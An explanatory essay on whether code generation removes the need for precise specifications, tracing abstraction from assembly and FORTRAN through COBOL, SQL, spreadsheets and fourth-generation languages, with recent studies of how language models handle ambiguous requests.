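# Can code generation remove the need for detailed specifications? Levels of abstraction in programming and the case for and against generated code

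## What are specifications, levels of abstraction and generated code?

Code generation means using one program to write another. In the 1950s, compilers such as FORTRAN's began writing machine instructions for programmers. Database languages such as SQL later let people ask for a result without describing how to find it. Each step let programmers leave out details that a machine could supply. Language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text, let people leave out even more, since they can write working programs from a request in ordinary English.

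People disagree about whether a person still has to say precisely what a program should do when a machine writes the code. They often use the same words for different things, so the terms need defining first.

A *specification* is a statement of what a program must do, whether in English, tests, logic or any other form. The philosopher Raymond Turner, whose account appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, says a specification has "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact", meaning that if the program and the specification disagree, the program is wrong. The encyclopedia gives the example of a phone app for a customer who wants to stop annoying calls from call centres. The specification is more definite than that wish. It requires the app to keep a list of call-centre numbers, update it every set number of days, check each incoming call against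 it and block the matches. Turner grants that the definition is an idealisation, because people do revise specifications, for instance when they find that one captures the customer's wish badly.

An *implementation* is code that carries out a specification, and a specification usually allows many different ones. *Designing Specifications* (2015), an MIT course text, describes a specification as a region in the space of all possible programs and an implementation as a single point. Its running example is a function that takes a list and a value and must return a position where the value occurs. One program searches from the front and another from the back. Given the list 7, 3, 7 and the value 7, they return different positions, and both are correct.

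### One request in four forms

Suppose the owner of a small firm wants, in early December 2026, to add up last month's unpaid invoices. On an imaginary but typical processor the program might look like this:

```
      SET   R1, 0             ; R1 holds the running total
      SET   R2, FIRST         ; R2 holds the address of a record
NEXT: IF R2 = END   GOTO DONE
      LOAD  R3, [R2+0]        ; status (1 = open)
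      IF R3 <> 1    GOTO SKIP
      LOAD  R3, [R2+8]        ; moment of issue
      IF R3 < NOV1  GOTO SKIP
      IF R3 >= DEC1 GOTO SKIP
      LOAD  R3, [R2+16]       ; amount remaining, in cents
      ADD   R1, R3
SKIP: ADD   R2, 24            ; each record takes 24 bytes
      GOTO  NEXT
DONE:
```

R1, R2 and R3 are registers, the few storage slots inside the processor. A programmer working at this level has to decide what each one holds and know that a record is 24 bytes long, but can still ignore how the circuits add two numbers.

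The same program as a loop, in a language like Python:

```
total = 0
for invoice in invoices:
    if invoice.status == "open" and NOV1 <= invoice.issued < DEC1:
        total = total + invoice.amount_remaining
```

The program no longer mentions registers or addresses. It is written at a higher *level of abstraction*, meaning a set of concepts in which one can write a program without mentioning the details beneath them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, computing hides information at one level without destroying it, so a programmer need not know where in memory a variable is stored, but something at a lower level must keep track of it. Often this is a *compiler*, a program that translates a language with a defined meaning into a lower-level one and preserves the meaning.

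In SQL, a language for querying databases, the loop disappears as well:

```
SELECT SUM(amount_remaining)
FROM invoices
WHERE status = 'open'
  AND issued >= '2026-11-01' AND issued < '2026-12-01';
```

The query describes the wanted sum, and the database software determines whether to read every invoice or use an index of dates. `SUM` is a *primitive*, a basic operation that a language, library or framework supplies ready-made. The loop had to build it from an assignment and an addition. (The two versions differ when no invoice matches. The loop gives 0, and the query gives NULL, SQL's marker for a missing value.) To run the query from inside a larger program, a programmer may also write lines that open a connection, send the text, fetch the row and close the connection. Those lines would be much the same for a query on another subject. Such repetitive code, which a tool requires but which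 has little to do with the problem, is *boilerplate*. Programmers often remove it by giving the repeated lines a name and a parameter, which turns them into a primitive that others can use.

The fourth form is the English sentence "add up last month's unpaid invoices", which contains no table, column or date.

### What the English sentence leaves open

Say the firm is in New York and has four invoices.

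| Invoice | Issued | Due | Amount | Already paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 November | 12 December | $1,000 | $0 |
| B | 20 November | 20 December | $600 | $400 |
| C | 25 October | 24 November | $500 | $0 |
| D | 30 November, 8 p.m. | 30 December | $300 | $0 |

The programs above give $1,500 if somebody has set the month's boundaries in New York time. That total is all of A and D, plus the $200 still owing on B. Counting B in full gives $1,900, and leaving it out gives $1,300. If "last month's" refers to the due date, only C qualifies and the total is $500. On a server that uses Coordinated Universal Time, five hours ahead of New York, D's issue time is 1 a.m. on 1 December, so the first total drops to $1,200. The programs would also mishandle a fifth invoice for €800, because each would add euros to dollars without converting them.

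Real billing systems settle some of this by convention. Stripe, a payments company, counts an invoice as paid only when nothing remains to pay, so B would stay "open". But Stripe also lets a firm mark an unpaid invoice as void or uncollectible, so an invoice that hasn't been paid can have any of three statuses. Stripe's *The Invoice object* lists separate fields for the amount due, the amount paid, the amount remaining, the currency and the time of creation, and the owner's sentence specifies none of them. Business questions commonly leave out such details. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026), on testing AI systems that answer these questions, lists time windows and local definitions of a metric among the things a system has to get right.

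### Details that affect the result and details that do not

Leaving out a detail is often harmless. The running total is the same whether it sits in register R1 or R7. The order in which the database reads the invoices doesn't change it either, at least while the program keeps money in whole cents. (If the program stores fractions in the usual binary form, rounding can make the last digits depend on the order, which is one reason careful programmers avoid storing money that way.) But the choice of which date decides an invoice's month can change the total, so leaving out that detail can cause errors.

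Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, state the difference exactly. A requirement is ambiguous for the purpose of writing code only if it has two plausible readings, I and I′, and some input x for which

F_I(x) ≠ F_I′(x),

where F_I(x) is the output that reading I calls for. One of their examples is an instruction to remove duplicate occurrences from a list. Given 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, a program that drops every repeated number returns 1, 3, 5, and a program that keeps the first of each returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. By the same test, invoice C is an input that separates "issued last month" from "due last month". No list of invoices separates R1 from R7.

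The test depends on what counts as output. A database that reads ten million rows instead of using an index returns the same total more slowly, and for some users a late total is wrong. Other differences in output may not matter to anyone. In *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, Hillel Wayne, who writes about formal specification, gives the example of a tool that converts miles to kilometres. The tool might multiply by 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609, so 100 miles comes out as 160, 161 or 160.9. Wayne calls a specification *sufficient* when the person who asked for the program would be satisfied with any good-faith implementation of it. By that standard, the owner's sentence may be sufficient. It is enough for someone who only wants to know whether customers owe about a thousand dollars or about a hundred thousand, but not for someone filing accounts.

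### Two kinds of code generator

Some code generators follow fixed rules. A typical one reads the column definitions of the invoice table and writes the code that loads, checks and saves a record. The same input always gives the same output, because the tool's author settled the choices in advance. The tool would stop with an error if given the owner's English sentence. A language model accepts the sentence and returns a program, and that program has to treat part-paid invoices in some way, even if nobody considered how it should.

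In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) tested how often four recent models mention such a choice. One simple case asks for the average rental price per day of some films. For two films priced at $6, one rented for two days and the other for six, averaging the daily prices gives ($3 + $1)/2 = $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average duration gives $6/4 = $1.50. For each of 204 such choices, they wrote three requests, one for each reading and one that left the choice open. They told the models to state any assumption and to supply queries for other readings. When asked for a particular reading, the models were right in 80–98% of cases. On the open request, they gave both readings in only 15–58% of the cases where they had shown they could compute both. The models could usually write the query for either reading but often did not report the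 choice, and more skill at writing SQL would not obviously fix that.

Xu and colleagues also looked at BIRD, a standard test of query writing, which includes a question about how many accounts in North Bohemia had made a transaction with a certain bank. The official answer is 2,260, which counts matching rows, but counting each account once gives 55. A query that failed to run would have alerted somebody. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) calls a plausible wrong number the expensive kind of failure because it reaches a dashboard with nothing to mark it as wrong.

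Asking the model again and comparing the answers is a limited check, because the answers can agree and all be wrong. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, gave three models from 2025 deliberately vague versions of short Python exercises and drew ten programs for each. On 23–55% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of vagueness, all ten programs behaved alike and failed the exercise's tests. One unaltered exercise asks for the maximum of a mixed list. Given 3, 7.5 and "cat", every program from the model they quote would return 7.5, while the exercise's author wanted the largest integer, 3. Many people would also choose 7.5, but the agreement among the ten programs gave no sign that the author meant something else.

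*Coding agents* now do much of this work. Simon Willison's *What is agentic engineering?* describes one as software that sends a language model the user's request and a list of tools, runs the tools the model calls, and repeats until it reaches the goal. Because one of the tools runs the code, the model can use the error messages to correct its mistakes.

The goal in that loop is a specification. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, describes a command that keeps an agent working until a condition written by the user is met, such as all tests in a certain folder passing. How much of the program's behavior this goal specifies depends on the tests. The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of a test that requires a function `Max` to return 3 when applied to 1, 3 and 2. This requirement is real but very incomplete, since a program that always returns 3 meets it. An agent could likewise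 pass a test on invoices A and B and still use the wrong date for C.

An agent could also ask the user about gaps in a specification. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this on programming tasks with known gaps, each with a list of questions worth asking. With a plain prompt, an agent built on GPT-5.5 asked 15% of the listed questions. The paper's own method turns the definition from Yang and colleagues into an experiment. For each candidate question, it invents two plausible answers, has the model write three programs under each, and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question if the majority outputs under the two answers differ on at least one input. With this filter, and a further step that drops questions settled by the user's earlier replies, the share rose to 37%, which still left most of the listed questions unasked.

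### Three disputes

Writers disagree about whether a specification can be short. In a 2025 talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Sean Grove of OpenAI showed a diagram with the specification at the top and the TypeScript, Rust and documentation derived from it. Gabriella Gonzalez (2026) replies in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* that a document precise enough to yield a working program reliably has to turn into code or something very like it. Much earlier, in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, the computer scientist Edsger W. Dijkstra doubted that instructing machines in English would make anyone's life easier. Wayne objects to equating specifications with code, arguing that they differ as long as more than one program satisfies the specification. The invoice query partly supports both sides, since it is much shorter than the machine instructions but just as formal.

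People also disagree about boilerplate. If language models write the same lines for opening a connection into thousands of programs, perhaps the language or library should have provided them as a primitive, as SQL provides `SUM`. Or perhaps the repetition no longer matters, because the lines now take almost no effort to produce.

Gonzalez describes a hope among enthusiasts that engineers will become managers who write specifications and hand them to teams of agents, and points out that this is worthwhile only if specifying the work takes less effort than doing it. Demand for programmers may well continue because, as Wayne's essay notes, people outside the trade have rarely managed to write formal specifications, even with tools made for them. The firm's owner can answer "by issue date or by due date?" without a programmer, but it is harder to notice that somebody has to ask. Much of the disagreement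 between the two sides is about how long noticing such questions will remain a programmer's job.

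## How did compilers take over work that programmers did by hand?

Programmers in the 1940s did by hand most of what a compiler does now. They decided where to store each number in memory, looked up the numeric code for every operation and wrote out the program in digits. Over about fifteen years, machines took over these tasks one at a time, while many experienced programmers insisted that the next task needed a person.

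### Looking up, copying and adding

Grace Hopper was a mathematician who programmed the Harvard Mark I for the US Navy during the Second World War. In *Keynote Address*, Hopper (1978) recalled that the machine's manual gave only the codes, and programmers had to work out the rest themselves. On later binary machines, programmers wrote instructions in octal, which uses only the digits 0 to 7. Hopper got so used to octal that she sometimes subtracted in it when doing her own accounts, which left them out of balance for three months.

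With *assembly language*, programmers no longer had to look up numbers. Each line still stands for one machine instruction, but the programmer writes a short word for the operation and a name for the address. A program called an assembler turns both into numbers. The machine-level invoice program in the previous section is written this way, with `ADD` for an operation and `SKIP` for a place in the program. Without names, a programmer who inserts an instruction has to correct every jump to the instructions after it, because their addresses have changed.

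Some programmers resisted even small conveniences. In *Programming in America in the 1950s* (1976), John Backus, who led the team that built FORTRAN at IBM, quotes a 1954 article about professional users who "strongly opposed the use of decimal numbers". They thought outsiders should not be instructing machines at all.

Programmers also saved work by reusing *subroutines*, pieces of code for common jobs. In 1944, when Hopper needed the sine of an angle below 45 degrees, she copied a colleague's routine out of his notebook. She didn't use the Mark I's built-in sine because it was designed for every angle, and she knew her problem involved only small ones. In England, Maurice Wilkes, David Wheeler and Stanley Gill designed a library of subroutines before their computer existed, with a more or less standard way of passing numbers in and out.

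A library spared programmers from working out a method again, but they still had to copy the code, and they made mistakes. A "B" would turn into a "13". The lines of each subroutine were also numbered from 0, so programmers had to add the subroutine's starting line to its jumps. If it began at line 200, a jump to line 5 became a jump to line 205. Hopper remarked that programmers are "lousy adders". Between October 1951 and May 1952 she wrote A-0, which had the UNIVAC I computer do the copying and adding. The programmer wrote a "call word" for each subroutine and specified its inputs and results. A-0 then fetched the subroutines from a library and joined them into one program. She called it a compiler because it compiled pieces from a library, but said in 1978 that nobody would call it that any more.

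A-0's successor, A-2, shortened what people had to write. In Hopper's example, a programmer wanting (x + y) × t wrote:

```
ADD 00X 00Y 00Z
MUL 00Z 00T 00W
```

The first line puts x + y in z, and the second puts z × t in w. The programmer still had to split the formula into single steps and name the result of each. As far as Backus could tell from an article of the time, users of A-2 in early 1954 also had to assign storage locations themselves.

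Other programs wrote code for one kind of job. Betty Holberton's Sort-Merge Generator took a description of some files and produced a program to sort and merge them, including the code to handle the tapes. It convinced Hopper that a computer could write programs. People in authority told her this was impossible because computers lacked human imagination. She replied that she could make a computer do anything "which I could completely define".

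### Imaginary machines and real formulas

Most early computers lacked floating-point arithmetic, which keeps track of the decimal point automatically, and index registers, which let a single instruction step through a list. Speedcoding, which Backus developed for the IBM 701 in 1953, supplied these features in software. Users wrote instructions for an imaginary, more convenient computer, and an *interpreter* carried them out one by one without first translating the whole program into machine code. Programmers no longer had to track decimal points, but they still had to break each formula into steps.

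At MIT, J. Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler built a system for the Whirlwind computer that accepted algebraic expressions and worked out the sequence of operations, a task programmers had done by hand. Variables had single-letter names, and users called functions by catalogue number. Backus calls the system the world's first algebraic compiler and dates it to January 1954 at the latest. Its programs ran about ten times slower than hand-coded ones, and for years hardly anyone wrote about it.

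Backus blames this neglect on a "priesthood" of programmers who wanted help with tedious clerical work but scorned any plan to let ordinary people program. The same memoir contains a more mundane explanation, that systems spread with the machines they ran on. Only one Whirlwind existed, while Speedcoding, which Backus came to see as "a curious jumble of compromises", was used at many of the eighteen sites that had a 701.

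### Why few people believed in FORTRAN in 1954

People in the 1950s used the phrase *automatic programming* for whatever part of the work machines were about to take over. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus (1981) writes that it is hard to convey how strongly programmers doubted automatic programming in 1954. The existing systems made computers run five or ten times slower. Programmers knew from experience how hard it was to organise loops and addresses well, and had concluded that nobody could automate efficient programming. Some promoters had also credited their systems with "almost human abilities" to understand what users needed, but anyone who looked closely found a program that did clerical chores, had many exceptions and was hard to use.

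Backus's account and Hopper's both come from people whom the skeptics had brushed off. Backus's memory could also fail. For years he said that the FORTRAN team got the idea of algebraic notation from Laning and Zierler, until a letter from May 1954 showed that the team had already planned to use it. But other details support the story, such as Hopper taking 200 copies of her paper on A-0 to a 1952 conference and carrying about 100 home.

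The skeptics also had some good reasons for doubt. When the FORTRAN team visited IBM's customers in late 1954 and early 1955, it told them the compiler would be ready in about six months, but the team didn't finish until April 1957. In a November 1954 report, the team predicted that FORTRAN would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging", which Backus later called hopelessly optimistic. The first version was weak even at finding syntax errors in users' statements.

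IBM paid for the project anyway, and Backus thought the economics of programming were one reason. In 1954 a computer centre's programmers usually cost at least as much as its computer, and debugging took between a quarter and a half of the computer's time. If a centre spent equal amounts on programmers and the machine, and half of the machine's time went on debugging, then programming and debugging accounted for $75 of every $100 spent, which is the "three-quarters" in Backus's history. With a quarter of the time on debugging, the figure was $62.50. The share was likely to rise because computers were getting cheaper.

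On these figures, a compiler that produced slow code could have saved money at one centre and lost it at the other. If it halved the cost of programming and debugging but doubled the cost of running finished programs, the first centre would pay $87.50 ($37.50 + $50) instead of $100, and the second would pay $106.25 ($31.25 + $75).

The FORTRAN team worried that programmers would not accept the system. Backus believed that if FORTRAN turned an ordinary scientific program into code that ran half as fast as a hand-written version, "acceptance of our system would be in serious danger". Programmers already expected automatic systems to be slow, and a few bad comparisons in the first months would have confirmed that expectation.

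IBM's next computer, the 704, made this harder because it had floating-point arithmetic and index registers built in. Earlier systems had spent most of their time on slow floating-point subroutines, which hid their inefficient handling of loops and addresses. If a hand-written program spends 90 seconds on arithmetic and 10 on this bookkeeping, a system that doubles the bookkeeping takes 110 seconds, only 10% longer. If the arithmetic becomes ten times faster, as it did on the 704, the hand-written program takes 19 seconds and the automatic one 29, or 53% longer.

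It is hard to know whether the FORTRAN team was right to worry so much about the speed of compiled code. Several other algebraic compilers were working before FORTRAN, partly because their designers didn't try to produce such fast code. In 1981, Backus still thought that inefficient compiled programs would have seriously delayed the spread of languages like FORTRAN.

### What the translator did with one formula

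Backus, Beeber and colleagues, in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, the 1957 paper that presented the finished compiler, begin with a solution of the equation Ax² + Bx + C = 0. A programmer could ask for it in one statement:

```
ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C)) / A
```

Here `*` means multiplication, `**` means "to the power of" and `SQRTF` takes a square root. In outline, the machine program did the following, shown on the right for A = 1, B = 6 and C = 5:

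```
T1   = B / 2.0         3
T2   = T1 * T1         9
T3   = A * C           5
T4   = T2 - T3         4
T5   = SQRTF(T4)       2
T6   = T5 - T1        -1
ROOT = T6 / A         -1
```

The formula contains B/2.0 twice, but the program computes it once and uses the result again. It squares that result by multiplying, which is faster than calling a general routine for powers. (Had the programmer written 2.01 as the exponent, the program would have needed the routine.)

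To put the operations in a correct order, the translator gave each one a level number based on the parentheses and the usual rules of algebra, such as multiplying before adding. It then removed repeated calculations and rearranged operations to use memory less often. If the next step needed a result that was still in the accumulator, the register where the 704 did its arithmetic, the translator left out the instructions to store it and load it again.

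The programmer no longer had to think about T1 to T6, but still had to choose the formula. The formula here gives only one of the equation's two solutions. It fails if A is zero, and it has no real-number answer if (B/2)² is smaller than AC. If the programmer needed the other solution, the compiler would still translate this formula correctly, and the program would give the wrong solution.

Most of FORTRAN's translator dealt with loops and tables of numbers. Suppose a table A has columns of 20 numbers each. The simple way to find the entry A(I,J) is to calculate its position from I + 20 × J every time. A good hand coder would instead add 20 to the previous address to move to the next column. The translator did the same for any loop written with `DO`, the language's command for repetition.

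The translator also decided which registers to use, a detail that the invoice example showed was harmless to leave out. It first wrote the program as if the 704 had unlimited index registers. Lois Haibt's part of the translator then simulated the program's flow, using random numbers to choose branches, to estimate how often each stretch would run. Sheldon Best's part fitted the program into the machine's three actual index registers and put most of the extra loading and storing where it would seldom run. Backus recalled that the code often astonished the team with efficient rearrangements they wouldn't have thought to make as programmers.

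All this analysis made compiling slow. Backus and Heising report in *FORTRAN* that a program containing only the word `STOP` took about a minute to translate. One of the first large programs took 20 minutes, and the translator spent half of that time working out how to use index registers in a program that didn't need them.

### How much work FORTRAN saved

The 1957 paper describes a programmer who took a one-day course, spent some more time with the manual and then wrote a program in four hours, using 47 statements. The 704 compiled them in six minutes into about 1,000 instructions. The first results were wrong. The programmer studied the output, found the faulty statement, rewrote it and compiled again, and the program was then correct. The programmer estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging.

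Backus and colleagues warn that one case says little about a system's usefulness, particularly when the system's developers choose it. Later writers have been less careful. IBM's *Fortran*, a page on the company's history, says the language reduced "as many as a thousand" instructions for a problem to 47, as if this were the usual result. An obituary of Backus on Find a Grave, a website of burial records, says FORTRAN cut the number of programming statements "by a factor of 20".

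That number probably goes back to the 1957 paper. 1,000 instructions from 47 statements is about 21 per statement, but the paper reports a range of 4 to 20 machine instructions per statement across all the early problems, so 20 was the top of the range. A year later, Backus gave the average as 7 in *Automatic Programming*. An unfinished program for proving theorems in geometry was on course for about 16,000 instructions from 3,000 to 4,800 statements, a ratio of 3 to 5. Long formulas and complicated loops produced the high ratios.

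Counting statements also overstates the saving in work. Backus reported in 1958 that each debugged instruction cost about a quarter as much with FORTRAN as with symbolic machine language. The finished programs had about the same number of instructions either way, so a job also cost about a quarter as much. People wrote a seventh as many lines, but they still had to decide what to compute and test the result. The FORTRAN team had hoped to cut coding and debugging to less than a fifth of the old effort.

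The cost figure came from the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that programmed under contract and kept careful records. It compared jobs written in FORTRAN with different jobs written in symbolic machine language, and programmers may have picked FORTRAN for the jobs that suited it. The FORTRAN team published all of these numbers itself. A fourfold saving is still believable, because customers could compare FORTRAN with their own hand coding and they kept using it. In an April 1958 survey of 26 sites with a 704, more than half used FORTRAN for most of their problems. Backus wrote that across some sixty sites, over half of the instructions were "thought to be produced by FORTRAN".

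### Planners, coders and scientists

In the 1940s many computing projects divided the work between planners and coders. The planners, usually scientists or mathematicians, chose a numerical method and laid out its steps, and the coders turned those steps into machine instructions. Women did much of the coding, which managers tended to regard as clerical work. "We were 'coders'," Hopper said of the Mark I group, because the word "programmer" had not yet arrived from England.

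The two jobs overlapped. Hopper had a doctorate in mathematics from Yale, and a programmer had to understand the problem to choose a sine routine for small angles. Backus and colleagues write that the general plan for solving a problem was often a small job compared with devising and coding the machine procedures.

Women who had worked as coders built several of the programs that automated coding. Holberton had been one of the first programmers of ENIAC, the US Army's wartime computer, before she wrote the Sort-Merge Generator. In 1952 Mildred Coss finished a generator that wrote the code for laying out printed reports. At IBM, Haibt planned and programmed a whole section of the FORTRAN translator. The 1957 paper and Backus's history both say that she did the flow analysis, although IBM credits her with the analysis of arithmetic expressions. Grace Mitchell joined in 1957 and wrote the beginners'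 manual, then most of the new code for FORTRAN II, which she delivered ahead of schedule.

FORTRAN let planners do without a separate coder. Backus says one goal of the team was a language in which engineers and scientists could write programs for the 704 themselves. By 1957, people with no programming background had completed courses of one to three days, with only the reference manual to learn from. Early users wrote programs for reactor shielding, helicopter design and weather prediction.

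Some of these programs might not have existed without FORTRAN. Some users writing programs to play chess or prove theorems told Backus that the task would be "virtually impossible" if they also had to deal with machine code. Professional programmers also used FORTRAN, including those at the Service Bureau Corporation, whose customers still paid others to write their programs.

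## What became of later attempts to do without programmers?

FORTRAN suited scientists who had formulas to compute, but businesses mostly had files of customers, wages and invoices. From 1959 onwards, vendors and researchers offered businesses a series of tools meant to let people get results from such files with less help from programmers, or none. Several worked well, and the number of programmers kept rising.

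### COBOL

In 1959 the US Department of Defense worried that it could not run the same data-processing programs on different computers. Press, in *Developing COBOL*, cites a survey from that year that put the average cost of programming at $800,000 per installation. A firm that bought a new machine had to pay again to translate its programs. Manufacturers and large users responded by designing COBOL (Common Business Oriented Language), whose statements look like English.

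*English instead of code* (Kushnirenko, 2026) describes COBOL as a language "invented so that programmers would no longer be needed". But Jean Sammet, who helped design COBOL, wrote in a history of the language, excerpted in XPUB's *Materials*, that the designers expected novice programmers to use it and managers to read it. They concentrated on making it easy to read but never set criteria or tests for readability.

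A manager could certainly read these lines:

```
IF AMOUNT-REMAINING IS GREATER THAN ZERO
    ADD AMOUNT-REMAINING TO TOTAL-UNPAID.
    ADD 1 TO UNPAID-COUNT.
```

But the first full stop ends the `IF`, so the program adds 1 to the count for every invoice, paid or not. With four unpaid invoices and six paid ones, the total is right but the count is 10. Shneiderman, in *The Relationship Between COBOL and Computer Science*, reports that programmers often missed the full stop that ends an `IF` when reading code, and sometimes when writing it. The designers apparently believed that English-like statements would make programs understandable to managers, but Shneiderman argues that a program's meaning is at least as hard to grasp as its grammar.

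COBOL's compiler handled most of the differences between machines. Programmers also described a file's layout once, in a separate part of the program, and then referred to its fields by name. Most people who wrote COBOL programs were trained programmers, and Shneiderman counts the large community they soon formed among the language's achievements.

### SQL

SQL went further than COBOL because its users don't describe a method at all. Chamberlin and Boyce presented its first version at IBM in 1974, in *SEQUEL*. They wanted to cut the cost of professional programming and to reach accountants, engineers, architects and urban planners who were willing to learn a simple query language. They thought menus or natural language more promising for people who weren't willing.

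Their language works on the *relational model* of the IBM researcher E. F. Codd, in which all data sits in tables. Suppose the firm from the invoice example has grown to 100,000 customers and 10 million invoices, and the owner wants to know what customers in Vermont still owe:

```
SELECT SUM(i.amount_remaining)
FROM customers c JOIN invoices i ON i.customer_id = c.id
WHERE c.state = 'VT' AND i.status = 'open';
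```

`JOIN` pairs each customer with that customer's invoices. The query doesn't mention where to start or what to read. A part of the database software, the *optimiser*, compares several methods, or *execution plans*, and picks the one it estimates to be cheapest. Two of the candidates are:

```
Plan 1
  read every customer and keep the ids of those in Vermont
  for each id:
      find that customer's invoices through the index on customer_id
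      add up the open ones

Plan 2
  read every customer and keep the ids of those in Vermont
  read every invoice once, in the order they lie on the disk:
      if it is open and its customer_id is among the ids, add it
```

The index lists where each customer's invoices are, by customer number. Suppose the disk stores rows in pages of 100, and each customer has 100 invoices scattered across the disk. Both plans read 1,000 pages of customers. With 50 customers in Vermont, Plan 1 then reads up to 5,000 pages of invoices, while Plan 2 reads all 100,000. If the owner asks about California instead, where the firm has 20,000 customers, Plan 1 may have to read 2 million pages of invoices.

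| State | Customers | Pages read by Plan 1 (at most) | Pages read by Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | 50 | 6,000 | 101,000 |
| California | 20,000 | 2,001,000 | 101,000 |

(These counts leave out the pages of the index itself, and assume that the computer keeps no page in memory for reuse.)

So the better method depends on the data and may change even if the query stays the same. The optimiser keeps statistics, such as the number of customers in each state, and uses them to estimate how much work each method would take.

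The optimiser can switch plans safely because SQL's operations have a defined meaning. For example, this equation holds whatever the tables contain:

σ(customers ⋈ invoices) = σ(customers) ⋈ invoices

Here ⋈ is the pairing that `JOIN` does, and σ keeps only the rows where the state is Vermont. The software can pick out the Vermont customers before or after the pairing and get the same result, though the amount of work differs greatly. If the statistics are out of date and the optimiser chooses Plan 1 for California, the query may need twenty times as many reads, but the total will still be correct. FORTRAN's translator improved a method the programmer had chosen, whereas SQL's optimiser finds the method itself, and rules like this one keep it from changing the answer.

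Users still have to say exactly which rows they want. One request in the 1974 paper is for employees who earn more than "any" employee in the shoe department. If two people there earn $8,000 and $12,000, it is unclear in English whether somebody earning $10,000 qualifies. Chamberlin and Boyce wrote `> ALL` in their query, which excludes that person. Without `ALL`, the query would have returned everyone who earns more than at least one employee in the shoe department, including the person earning $10,000.

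The paper also gives an example in which the word "and" is ambiguous. In a small table, John works in the shoe department under Bob, and Bill works in toys under Frank. Fred is in shoes under Frank in one row and in toys under Bob in another. A query for rows that have both the shoe department and Bob returns John. A query that lists the people in shoes and the people under Bob, then keeps the names on both lists, returns John and Fred. An accountant would have to notice that these are different questions before choosing between them.

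Some accountants and analysts did learn SQL, but professionals took on much of the work of writing really complex queries, which Chamberlin and Boyce had never suggested would be simple. Kushnirenko points out that a language meant for any accountant produced its own specialists, the database administrators and data engineers. The optimiser depends on decisions these specialists make. Plan 1, for instance, is only practical if somebody has created the index on `customer_id`.

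SQL is still the dominant query language after more than fifty years. Gatterbauer writes in *An Extended Tutorial and Vocabulary for Relational Language Design* that machines now generate a growing share of queries and people read them, so the readability that SQL's designers wanted helps people check queries as well as write them.

### Spreadsheets

VisiCalc, the first widely sold spreadsheet program for personal computers, appeared in 1979. A spreadsheet user types a formula such as `=B2-C2` into a cell. The software works out which cells depend on which others and recalculates them in a workable order after each change. Users don't write loops, and most probably wouldn't say they were programming.

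Spreadsheets came closest of the tools of this period to letting people manage without a programmer. Rich and Waters (1992), in *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, judge that they "succeeded admirably" at letting users get results on their own, but add that maintaining a complex spreadsheet differs very little from maintaining a program. Suppose the firm's owner totals four invoices with `=SUM(D2:D5)` and types a fifth into row 6 a month later. The total leaves it out and no error appears. An owner who doesn't think of the sheet as a program has less reason than a programmer to test for this.

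### Fourth-generation languages

The best-known book title to express this hope is the consultant James Martin's *Application Development Without Programmers*. Willison (2025), in a post with the same title, quotes the book's preface, which is more cautious. In the preface, Martin argued that computers had become cheaper than people and that most computers would have to work "at least in part without programmers".

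Martin was writing about what vendors sold as *fourth-generation languages*, or 4GLs, the earlier generations being machine code, assembly language and languages such as COBOL. Users of a 4GL were supposed to tell the computer what they wanted, not how to do it. *Guide to the Selection and Use of Fourth Generation Languages* (Gray, 1986), written for the US National Bureau of Standards, compares two programs that print the names and addresses of customers in a range of postal codes. The 4GL version has three lines and the BASIC version has 19. The comparison slightly favours 4GLs because Gray made up the language for the example. Most of the extra BASIC lines open and close the file, step through the records and handle errors. 4GL products took over this work, much of which is boilerplate.

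*'Programming' by End Users* (1981), published in the trade newsletter EDP Analyzer, reports on visits to firms that used these products. At the American Society of Corporate Secretaries, which had a staff of 13, an administrator set up the membership files alone with a system named CREATE. At the publisher Scholastic, a vice president and the sales manager produced a set of sales reports in less than a week by revising drafts on a terminal. The vice president thought conventional programming would probably have taken months.

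The newsletter presented these cases as a sign of the future, but some of the users it describes already had computing experience. The Scholastic vice president had once run the company's data processing. Dart Industries, a holding company, picked people with computer experience for its first classes and had trained about 25 by the time of the report. It had also made three employees full-time or part-time advisers, who wrote twenty standard reports for the others to run. Neither of the Society's files needed complicated logic. Dart's sixty-person information systems department said it could now spend more time on complex systems, and nobody at Dart seems to have suggested closing it.

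*An Analysis of Application Generators* says the products had "phenomenal success" in business applications that mostly store and retrieve data, and asks whether the approach could extend to other fields. Gray recommends 4GLs for reports, one-off queries, prototypes and jobs that run infrequently. The guide warns that they may be unsuitable for air traffic control or running a refinery, and that they become harder to use as applications become more complex.

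In 1985, New Jersey's Division of Motor Vehicles began using a system that the accounting firm Price Waterhouse had built in IDEAL, a fourth-generation language (4GL). De Masters, reporting for the Asbury Park Press, describes slow responses, too few terminals and a backlog of 1.4 million transactions. Lawmakers held at least three public hearings about the problems (New Jersey Assembly, 1985). A senior state lawyer wrote that the language was "grossly inadequate" for the job, though this wasn't a neutral diagnosis, because the state was in a dispute with its contractor. Registering vehicles means storing and retrieving records, which 4GLs were supposed to do best, but the system ran into trouble because of the number of people using it at once.

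Part of the difficulty was that nobody could say what a 4GL was. According to Gray, hundreds of products carried the label, but it had no agreed definition. In a passage that the research firm INPUT quotes, Codd complains that the term had no definition "worth its salt" and no theory behind it. INPUT subtitled its 1985 report on the subject, *Fourth Generation Languages Update*, "Potential Unrealized". SQL, which vendors often sold alongside 4GLs or inside them, had both a definition and a theory, and it outlived most 4GLs.

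### CASE tools and code from diagrams

Other tools wrote source code for programmers instead of replacing them with a simpler language. EDP Analyzer (1975) described generators that produced COBOL from a set of parameter values. The computer-aided software engineering (*CASE*) tools of the 1980s extended this to whole projects. Analysts drew the flow of data through a business on screen, the tool checked that the drawings were consistent, and the more ambitious products then wrote the program and the database definitions.

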